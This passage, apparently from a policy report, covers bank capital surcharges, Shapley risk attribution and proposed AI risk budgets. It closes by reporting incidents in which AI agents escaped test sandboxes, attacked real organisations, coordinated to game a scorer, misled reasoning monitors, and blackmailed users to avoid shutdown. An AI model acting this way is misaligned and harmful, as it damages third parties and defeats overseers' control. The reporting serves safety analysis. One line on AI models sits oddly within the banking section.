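The ranges reflect only statistical uncertainty in the fitted curve. The choice of reference bank matters much more, and it is a political decision about how much damage to tolerate. Under the international method, the $50 billion bank scores 3 and the bank on the dividing line scores 130, so using the second as the reference permits 43 times as much expected damage from every large bank.

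The Federal Reserve chose a score for the bank on the dividing line between GSIBs and other banks, and it could have chosen any score within a wide gap in the data. Under the international method, the eighth-highest American score was 146 and the ninth was 51, and the Federal Reserve chose 130 to match the Basel standard. Under the American method, the gap was between 85 and 213, and it chose 100, which is stricter. Each American GSIB must calculate both surcharges and hold the higher, according to a Federal Reserve (2015) staff memo.

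The Basel Committee got lower figures from the same rule. It assumed that the most important bank's failure would do three to five times the damage of an ordinary bank's. Using historical returns, it estimated a maximum surcharge of just under 2% to just over 2.5%, whereas the Federal Reserve's formula gives 2.4% to 3.5% for the same range of relative damage. A second method, which infers the probability of failure from share prices, gave 5% to 8%. The committee settled on 1% to 2.5% by "policy judgment" and let countries set higher surcharges. It also added an empty 3.5% band above that range to discourage banks from growing into it.

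### Objections to the calibration

In *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021) of the Federal Reserve object that the Basel version of the surcharge has no explicit formula for the probability of failure, that nobody has tied its scores to measured damage, and that supervisors picked the reference score of 130 by consensus. They describe the reference bank as the most important one that authorities would let fail without an extraordinary rescue, which is probably the clearest statement of the tolerance behind the rule.

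The data on large losses are also limited. The Federal Reserve noted that government rescues had hidden some of the worst losses and that failed banks drop out of the data. Regulators had tightened other rules since the crisis, which should make losses rarer. The Federal Reserve assumed that these effects roughly cancel out, but could not measure any of them.

The Financial Services Forum (2025), which lobbies for the largest American banks, has used the same equation to argue for lower surcharges. It claims that rules requiring big banks to issue debt that can absorb losses have cut their probability of failure by 30% and the damage a failure would cause by 10%. Expected damage would then be 37% lower, which on the Federal Reserve's curve would justify cutting the surcharge by about one percentage point. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the two estimates, which are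 hard to check without failures. It also assumes that regulators should hold the expected damage they tolerate constant and turn every safety improvement into a lower surcharge.

Another difficulty is how to adjust scores for growth over time. International scores are shares of a total that the Basel Committee updates every year, so if every bank doubled in size, all the scores and surcharges would stay the same. The American method uses fixed coefficients from 2015, so scores rise as the economy grows. Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) objects that the Federal Reserve promised to re-evaluate these coefficients periodically but didn't do so until 2026. A yearly adjustment for economic growth is reasonable if the damage from a bank's failure should be judged relative to the size of the economy, but it lets that damage rise in dollars.

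In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lower coefficients with yearly adjustments, and by December it was still preparing the final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported a change to how the score measures short-term borrowing, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about it. A change in the formula can shift the burden from one firm to another even when no firm's risk has changed.

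### Gaming the score

Under the Basel standard, banks report figures for the end of the financial year, so a bank can reduce its trading in December and expand it again in January. Supervisors call this window dressing. The American proposal would use averages instead, according to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework Targeted Recalibration with Strategic Implications*.

The surcharge also rises in steps, which affects when banks grow. In the American rule, the surcharge is 1% for scores from 130 to 229 and 1.5% at 230. A bank at 130 can raise its score by 76% without a higher surcharge, although the formula would require about 1.2 points more capital, while a bank that moves from 229 to 230 must hold half a point more. Jiron and colleagues propose a surcharge that rises smoothly, which would remove most of the reward for staying just below a step. The Federal Reserve had preferred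 steps because small changes in a bank's score would then rarely change its surcharge, which makes planning easier.

Splitting a bank can weaken the limit, as splitting a Dutch chemical plant can. Suppose the large bank in the example splits into five banks that are each as damaging as the reference bank. Each may now fail once in 100 years instead of once in 500, so the expected damage rises from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. If the five still hold the same kinds of loans, a single shock could make them all fail, and the $500 billion disaster could become up to five times as likely. Regulators still want large banks to shrink, because a smaller failure is easier to manage.

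### Two ways to divide a total

*Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) divides the risk of the whole system among the banks, whereas the expected-impact rule starts from one bank and doesn't produce a figure for the system.

The simplest method bases each bank's share on its marginal contribution, which is how much the system's risk would fall if that bank disappeared. The alternative is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. A bank's Shapley value is the average amount of risk it adds when it joins the system, across every possible order of joining.

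Suppose there are three banks, and an analyst has estimated the yearly expected damage, in billions of dollars, if only certain banks existed:

- 10 with only A, 6 with only B, and 4 with only C;
- 22 with A and B, 16 with A and C, and 14 with B and C;
- 35 with all three.

A and B would account for 16 separately, but they account for 22 together because each makes the other's failure worse. The marginal contribution of A is 35 − 14 = 21, since B and C alone would leave a risk of 14. For B it is 35 − 16 = 19, and for C it is 35 − 22 = 13.

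The Shapley value requires all six orders of joining:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 19 | 6 | 35 |
| B, A, C | 16 | 6 | 13 | 35 |
| B, C, A | 21 | 6 | 8 | 35 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 19 | 4 | 35 |
| C, B, A | 21 | 10 | 4 | 35 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 12 | 8 | 35 |

The Shapley values always add up to the total, here 35, because the amounts in every row do. The banks' separate risks add up to only 20, and their marginal contributions add up to 53. The marginal contributions exceed the total because they count the interaction between A and B in full for both banks, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

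Each of the five equivalent AI models described earlier has a marginal contribution of zero, but its Shapley value is a fifth of the total because it comes first in a fifth of the possible orders.

A regulator deciding whether to close A should use the marginal figure, because closing it would cut the damage by 21, not 15. The Shapley value is better for dividing responsibility for the whole 35, because its shares add up to that total.

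### From shares to limits

Tarashev and colleagues also tested how a regulator could keep the risk of a whole banking system within a fixed limit. They measured this risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes, and calculated how much capital the banks would need in total under three policies: giving every bank the same probability of failure, equalising the banks' Shapley values relative to their size, or minimising total capital.

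| Banking system | Equal probability of failure | Equal contributions | Least capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal banks, five of them more exposed to shocks that hit all banks | 4.0% of assets | 3.8% | 3.78% |
| Four large, less exposed banks and sixteen small, more exposed ones | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

In the first system, equal contributions are cheaper than equal probabilities because they put more capital into the more exposed banks, where it does most to prevent joint failures. In the second, equal contributions put more capital into the large banks, although it would prevent more joint failures in the small ones. An even division may therefore not be the cheapest way to meet a total, which was also Jongejan's objection to equal limits for Dutch plants. The total in these examples is illustrative, and a regulator would still have to set it.

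A bank's share of the risk also grows faster than its size, other things being equal, because a larger bank is more likely to be part of an extreme loss. In one hypothetical system, banks a little over five times as large as the others each had about 18 times as much of the risk. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proves the general result.

A bank's share of system-wide risk can change even if the bank itself doesn't. In another of the hypothetical systems, three large banks always held 40% of the assets and small banks held the rest. When the number of small banks rose from 5 to 25, the large banks' share of the risk rose from 43% to 68%, although total risk fell slightly. A firm with a fixed Shapley allowance could therefore exceed it because of changes at its rivals.

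### Where the numbers come from

Tarashev and colleagues studied a system of 20 real banks, using estimates based on share prices at the end of 2007 for the banks' probabilities of failure and the links between them. The fourth-largest contributor to system-wide risk had a relatively high probability of failure, but it was among the smallest banks and the least exposed to common shocks, so a regulator using size alone would have missed it.

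Share prices are available quickly and reflect what many investors know. But they also reflect hopes of a government rescue, they tend to be highest while dangers are building up, and some savings banks have no shares. They are even less suited to AI developers, because they mostly reflect expected earnings. Deaths from an attack would affect a developer's share price only if investors expected the company to pay for them or lose business. Banks also lose money often enough for statisticians to extrapolate from ordinary bad years to failures, while AI catastrophes have no comparable record.

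Shapley values require even more data, because someone must estimate the risk of every possible group of firms. Three banks form seven groups, 20 form about a million, and 40 form about a trillion. A computer can work through many of these groups if it has a model of how firms fail together, but errors in that model affect every firm's share of the risk. The simplest version of the bank model covered only shocks from outside the banking system. *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) extended it to banks that pass losses to one another.

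The Basel Committee considered using models to estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk, but decided they were too early in their development and might miss some of the ways a bank matters to the financial system. It chose the simpler scores instead and kept the same basic structure when it revised the standard in 2018.

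## Proposals for an AI risk budget across biological, cyber and autonomy risks

Researchers who want to limit total AI risk have no record comparable to the decades of ordinary losses that bank supervisors could study before choosing a score. Much of their work is therefore about how to turn an agreed total into a test that someone can run on a model.

### Who should set the total

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits. Companies already accept some risk each time they release a model, and they have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Setting the limit in advance makes that harder. But a regulator could not estimate the total risk on its own, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points.

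A national regulator would also be deciding for people in other countries. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because companies sell their services globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

They describe three ways to set the acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already take, using another industry's level, or weighing costs against benefits. They think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may have no parallel elsewhere. Shipping regulators have done something similar, using aviation to estimate how much benefit, measured by company revenue, outweighs the risk of one death. For AI, revenue would miss benefits such as scientific advances.

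Their rule that a limit must be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios doesn't determine how to divide the total risk among domains. If society tolerates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe across all three domains, any three limits that add up to 1 in 1,000 would do, such as 1 in 2,000 for cyber and 1 in 4,000 each for biology and autonomy. Koessler and colleagues see practical reasons for separate limits. Regulators could use numerical limits in the domains with better data, and different government departments may hold the information on different risks. Someone would still have to check that the separate limits don't add up to more than the total.

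### From society's tolerance to a developer's tests

Campos and colleagues would let developers "spend" risk budgets on different capabilities, but they do not describe how to divide society's risk tolerance into those budgets. Each developer would split its budget according to its strategy, the model's intended focus and expert advice on the benefits of each capability. A developer that concentrates on coding might give a larger share to cyber risk.

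If developers choose how to divide their own risk budgets, nobody controls the total for each domain. Suppose eight developers each receive an eighth of the national risk budget, and all of them allocate 70% of their share to cyber risk because coding models sell well. Each developer stays within its budget, but cyber risk takes up 70% of the national budget, which the regulator may not have intended.

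The budget may not even cover all of one company's models. Campos and colleagues want each developer to keep a register that lists, for each risk, the level of "the riskiest model". A developer with five equally risky models would therefore record the same level as a developer with one such model.

One way to turn a share of the risk budget into tests is to pair two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get round them. Once a model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the score and the strength of the safeguards determines the third.

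Suppose a model with a given score would, without safeguards, create a 4% yearly chance of an attack causing more than $500 million in damage, and that safeguards reduce this risk in proportion to the share of attempts they block. The table shows how the required safeguards depend on who shares a 1% tolerance.

| Who shares the 1% | Risk allowed for this model | Attempts its safeguards must block |
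|---|---|---|
| This model alone | 1% | 75% |
| Eight developers with one such model each | 0.125% | 97% |
| Eight developers with five such models each | 0.025% | 99.4% |

If one of the eight developers with a single model can block only 90% of attempts, it must limit the model's capabilities so that the risk without safeguards is no more than 1.25%. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can adjust. A developer that cannot meet the control target would have to stop development until it can.

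### Estimating an attack step by step

The 4% in that example would have to come from a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out one method, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes. Analysts choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack. For each scenario, they estimate how often people try, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much harm follows. The analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much a model with a certain benchmark score would change each number. Since the experts give ranges, a computer draws values from them many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

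Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse*. They estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance of success at each step and the damage. AI increased the estimated risk for all types of attack, sometimes by making new attacks possible and sometimes by letting attackers work faster or with less skill.

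Expert panels are slow and expensive, so the team also had language models stand in for the experts. Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is partly circular, because the models making the estimates resemble the ones being assessed. More capable models might also detect the purpose of the exercise and skew their answers.

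### A dollar figure for cyber risk

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to look for minimum standards that all developers could share. For each kind of attack *j*, they multiply the yearly number of attempts (*N*), the chance of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the products with and without AI, summed over all kinds of attack:

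$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

One analysis assumes that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and splits that cost among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add to the cost if anyone could use it.

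| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, fraud, simple malware and ransomware against smaller firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Advanced attacks on well-defended organisations, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

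For ransomware against large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. The AI model adds 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, for another $12 billion, which counts only the added attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and raised their success rate from 50% to 60%, the added damage would be $32 billion.

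The 60% success rate comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Multiplying the chances of success at each step, mostly taken from Barrett and colleagues, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues report the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% for both kinds of attack on large firms would cut their $18 billion figure to about $2.5 billion.

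They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### How much access to remove

Dividing an acceptable harm by $67.9 billion gives the share of the harm from public access that a developer may leave unprevented. That share is about 1.5% for a benchmark of $1 billion a year and 0.74% for $500 million. A developer would therefore have to prevent more than 98% of the harm through identity checks, monitoring, refusals and protection against theft of the model.

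These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion. If it costs $100 billion, the developer could leave about 7% of the exposure in place and still meet the $1 billion benchmark, but if it costs $1 trillion, the developer could leave only 0.7%. Anterola and colleagues estimate that restricting a model to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion. But they assumed each safeguard's effectiveness without citing sources, and they call the percentages targets for auditors to check.

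The sum covers the kinds of attack for one model, but not other models or developers. If eight developers each offered one model with exactly $1 billion of harm a year, the combined harm could reach $8 billion, or less if the models were substitutes for each other. To keep the combined harm to $1 billion with equal shares, each developer would have to cut exposure to about 0.18% of public access.

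The minimum standard, or floor, that they propose for cyber risk also applies to each model. A developer would have to add safeguards if its model completed the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview would both have triggered this requirement. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own cyber threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

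The floor is meant not to depend on one lucky attempt, so it applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger the floor. The test can also miss a dangerous model, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

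The floor would not keep total harm near the benchmark either. On the same estimates, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm if the public could use it, because fraud and phishing don't need that level of skill. Anterola and colleagues say the floor does not depend on the dollar figures, and justify it by the jump from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. That jump is a reasonable trigger for more scrutiny, but it does not divide a total level of acceptable risk.

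Outside evaluators could check the floor by running the simulation, but no authority can enforce it across companies. California's SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared standard.

### A billion dollars a year or in one incident

The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, where it describes the damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with expected damage over a year, most of which comes from many small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude figure.

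In their figures, only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion in damage on average: disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromising systems on a national scale ($10 billion). The model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one every 380 years. A regulator concerned with catastrophes would therefore see a far smaller problem than one concerned with total damage, which is 68 times the benchmark.

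The interval of 380 years understates the risk, however. The model also adds 0.35 attacks a year through software suppliers, with average damage of $500 million. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, a catastrophe would occur about every 27 years. The actual frequency depends on how widely damage varies between attacks, but the calculation uses only averages. A budget for catastrophes would need something closer to an F-N curve for each kind of attack.

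### Biological weapons and automated research

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They found too little evidence to estimate any of the formula's terms. Analysts can use breach reports to correct a bad estimate of cyber risk, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so there are too few cases to check an estimate against.

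One way to estimate biological risk is to divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each. If an attacker has several possible routes, the method combines their chances, so three independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 27% chance that at least one works. Models already score near the top of tests on planning, but the physical stages have no good tests. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores on written laboratory plans by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the trials were small and the differences may be noise.

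They therefore describe a floor that could apply once the data exist. It would trigger if AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, even after allowing for uncertainty, with the gains concentrated in the physical stages. The focus on physical stages makes sense for spotting a new danger, but a risk budget would also have to count gains in planning. If the chances of success at each stage multiply together, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, however hard the laboratory work remains. The resulting risk might still be tiny, but the budget has to count it at its actual size.

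In place of autonomy, they cover automated AI research, which could make loss of control more likely. They consider it impossible for now to model the ways it could cause harm, so they test whether a company's models have improved at five times the normal rate or more for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's rule of five times the normal speed for three months with Anthropic's rule of double speed for a year, since both yield twelve extra months of progress.

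They used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had normally gained about 16 points a year. Between November 2025 and April 2026 the models gained at a rate of nearly 44 points a year, 2.7 times as fast, which did not cross the threshold. The figure measures the speed of progress, not the chance or severity of harm, so a regulator could not add it to cybercrime losses in dollars. It also doesn't show whether AI caused the speed-up, although Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress would be worrying whatever the cause.

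The table sets out their assessment, with loss of control added from Jackson and colleagues.

| Risk | Unit | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Dollars a year | Damage estimates, breach reports, simulated attacks | Measured effects of safeguards |
| Biological misuse | Casualties | Knowledge tests and a few small trials | A test of the whole process, and expert estimates for each stage |
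| Automated AI research | Speed of progress | Several years of benchmark scores | Whether AI caused any speed-up, and what harm would follow |
| Loss of control | – | Scenarios | Historical parallels |

### Errors that point the same way

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, give reasons to expect many estimation errors to be in the same direction. Fewer errors would then cancel out when a regulator added up the shares than if the errors were random.

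Analysts can model only some of the ways an AI system might cause harm, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound is enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator who wants to enforce a limit needs an upper bound.

Most models also assume that the chances at each step are independent, although a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose experts think an AI's success rate on each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of completing both steps is 25% if the two rates are unrelated, but 41% if they are always the same. Modelling these links quickly becomes difficult, because five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten quantities have forty-five.

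Nobody can test the estimates against catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several imperfect models, much as weather forecasters do, and seeing where the results agree. Two models might give different figures for yearly damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another. That ranking would help a company decide what to work on first, but it wouldn't help a regulator judge whether the total was over the limit, because that depends on the size of the estimates.

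### A budget inside one system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose continually estimating the risk of an AI system in use and intervening when it gets too high. They divide the system's total risk budget among its training data, its hardware, and its models and algorithms, rather than among risk domains. A monitor would infer each part's risk from how the system behaves, and might then restrict the AI system's computing power or the data it can use.

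Each part has to stay within its own share, so a low risk from the hardware can't make up for a high risk from the model. Before 2016, the limits on American rocket launches had the same drawback, because each of three hazards had its own limit.

Dividing risk this way is harder than dividing it among domains, because the parts cause harm only in combination. Removing the data, the hardware or the model would remove all the risk, so each part's marginal contribution is the whole risk. Banerjee and Raju say their split is a working convention that does not claim the parts are independent. They assign risk from interactions between the parts to one part or another, according to how the system rates the parts. A regulator could adopt their continual checks on how much of a budget a system has used, but their split would not help divide a total among biological, cyber and autonomy risks, or among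 developers.

### One unit for all three domains

Koessler and colleagues argue for expressing different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Companies that set capability thresholds separately for each domain may unknowingly accept far more risk in one than in another, and so misdirect their safety work. With a common unit, a regulator could set the same limit for each domain. They concede that companies could spend consistently on safety across domains by estimating the risks, without setting any limits.

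Equal limits would not guarantee sensible spending either. Suppose $10 million would prevent either 50 expected deaths from biological misuse or five from cyberattacks. The money should go to biology, even if biological risk is below its limit and cyber risk is slightly above. Measuring both risks in a common unit makes this clear, but a rule requiring each domain to meet its own limit would send the money to cyber.

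The main objection in principle is that deaths, money and loss of control over AI cannot sensibly be added together. Koessler and colleagues agree that comparing them involves hard value judgements, such as how much a human life is worth, but reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly when they release models. The definitions of severe harm described earlier support this reply, because each pairs a number of casualties with an amount of damage. The ratio is $20 million per casualty in SB 53, $10 million in New York's original bill and very roughly $100 million in OpenAI's framework. These ratios are not meant as exchange rates, but anyone who uses the definitions to compare domains is applying one, and the rates differ about tenfold.

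Campos and colleagues avoid comparing harms across domains by letting each domain have its own unit, such as economic damage for cyber and casualties for biology. But a developer that divides one budget between the two needs to know how much it must reduce cyber risk to take on more biological risk. Even if the budget counted only catastrophes, someone would have to decide how many dollars of damage are as catastrophic as a given number of deaths.

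Unreliable estimates are a more serious obstacle. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Companies can adjust these thresholds for other considerations, but adding up the shares in a budget requires the estimates themselves. The top of the range for the yearly cost of cybercrime is ten times the bottom, and there is no figure for biology, so a total for the two would mostly reflect a guess about biology.

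Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the overall result. Dividing the work makes deliberate manipulation by one person harder, but it would not catch a mistaken assumption that all the assessors share, such as that the stages are independent.

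If developers can move their risk budget between domains, they benefit more from low estimates. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 share and puts its biological risk at 4 in 10,000. If it lowers that estimate to 1 in 10,000, it can take on an extra 3 in 10,000 of cyber risk. Nobody can check the lower biological estimate against the record, while the added cyber risk is much easier to measure. Letting developers sell unused shares to each other would have the same effect across companies. Until estimates in the different domains are about equally reliable, a regulator would do better to set a separate share for each domain that developers can't move, even if that makes safety more expensive.

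## Failures that AI models and developers share

In the forty-model example, the answer depended heavily on whether the models fail independently. Some evidence on this comes from 2026, when models from four developers broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Many of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the released product's safeguards to find out what the model could do without them, which leaves the barrier between the test and the internet as the main protection.

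### One contractor, four companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how its Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had built the exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

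Within a week, OpenAI and Meta had also reported break-ins during Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since described all four developers' breaches as the same issue. Counting each announcement as a separate failure would therefore give four failures, although all four involved the same faulty supplier.

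Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. All six involved Irregular's tests, and four hit the same organisation, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Independent failures would more likely have been scattered. OpenAI and Google described similar coincidences, so the exercises seem to have shared a design flaw as well as an open connection. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in Irregular's tests, dating from January, so the fault had apparently gone unnoticed for about half a year.

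Two other incidents that summer had different causes.

| Where it happened | Whose models | How they reached real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | A connection left open by mistake |
| A British government test | OpenAI, Anthropic | Internet access given on purpose, with unclear limits |
| OpenAI's own test (the Hugging Face attack) | OpenAI | The models broke out through an unknown software flaw |

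The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the British test, letting the models download tools from the internet but not specifying what else they could do there. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the test's limits, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that the other company's agent had left exposed. One developer's failure thus made another's easier, much as one bank's failure can weaken other banks.

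Irregular's tests and the Hugging Face attack also share a trigger, since many of the models involved could not complete their tasks as intended. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after failing to find the answer in its simulated target. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, and after a fault in Anthropic's software blocked that attempt, it tried seven more times. OpenAI's agents had the same problem on a much larger scale.

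The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. That explains why the connection was open, but not why the models reacted differently. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

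Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Those percentages show how a shared fault and a model's own behaviour combine. Suppose a contractor that tests four developers' models has a 1 in 100 chance a year of leaving a connection open, and if it does, each model has an independent 80% chance of doing serious harm. Each model then has a 0.8% yearly chance of doing harm, and the chance that all four do is 0.4%, compared with about 1 in 240 million if the four failures were independent. If each model instead had a 30% chance of doing harm when the connection was open, the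 expected number of harmful models would fall by a factor of less than three, but the chance that all four do harm would fall fiftyfold, to about 1 in 12,000.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

During a hacking test on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents (running copies of a model that act by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment gave the agents no direct access to the internet, but according to OpenAI (2026), they got out through a previously unknown flaw in software for installing packages.

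Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the shared package software. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, to get passing scores on impossible tasks.

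The 700 agents are 58% of those that used the message board, but at most about 3.5% of all those launched, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. The 58% describes how copies behave once they are in contact, which is very different from how each would behave alone, so it is not the chance that any one copy would attack a company. One agent had paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part, so even copies of one model did not all fail together.

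The shared trigger was a set of bad tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One internal research model was behind most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so the failure involved two models from one developer.

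The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks none could have achieved alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to inform the others. Testing each copy separately and adding up the results would therefore have understated the risk.

METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read the transcripts, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. The incident is good evidence that copies can fail together, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

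### Wrong in the same way

Models can share weaknesses without sharing a contractor or a message board. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. For each pair of models, it looked only at the questions both got wrong.

| Set of models | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
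|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 13% | 42% |
| 71 models | 33% | 60% |

Models gave the same wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Frontier models are therefore probably among the least likely to fail independently.

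The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It also measures whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas a regulator needs to know how often they are both wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. If the shortlists had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm, which is the product of the 20 rejection rates. The actual share was around 20%, about sixty times as high. Not all of the gap comes from shared errors, since some of those applicants were presumably just weak and some firms would have drawn the same model.

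Shared errors also weaken safeguards in which one AI model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks and its monitor misses 1 in 10 cases of misbehaviour. If these failures are independent, 1 task in 1,000 ends in undetected misbehaviour. If whatever misleads the model also misleads the monitor, the figure could be close to 1 in 100.

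Some evidence suggests that models from different developers misbehave in similar ways. Anthropic reported that, in simulations, models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. This suggests a common tendency, but not that the models would act on it at the same time.

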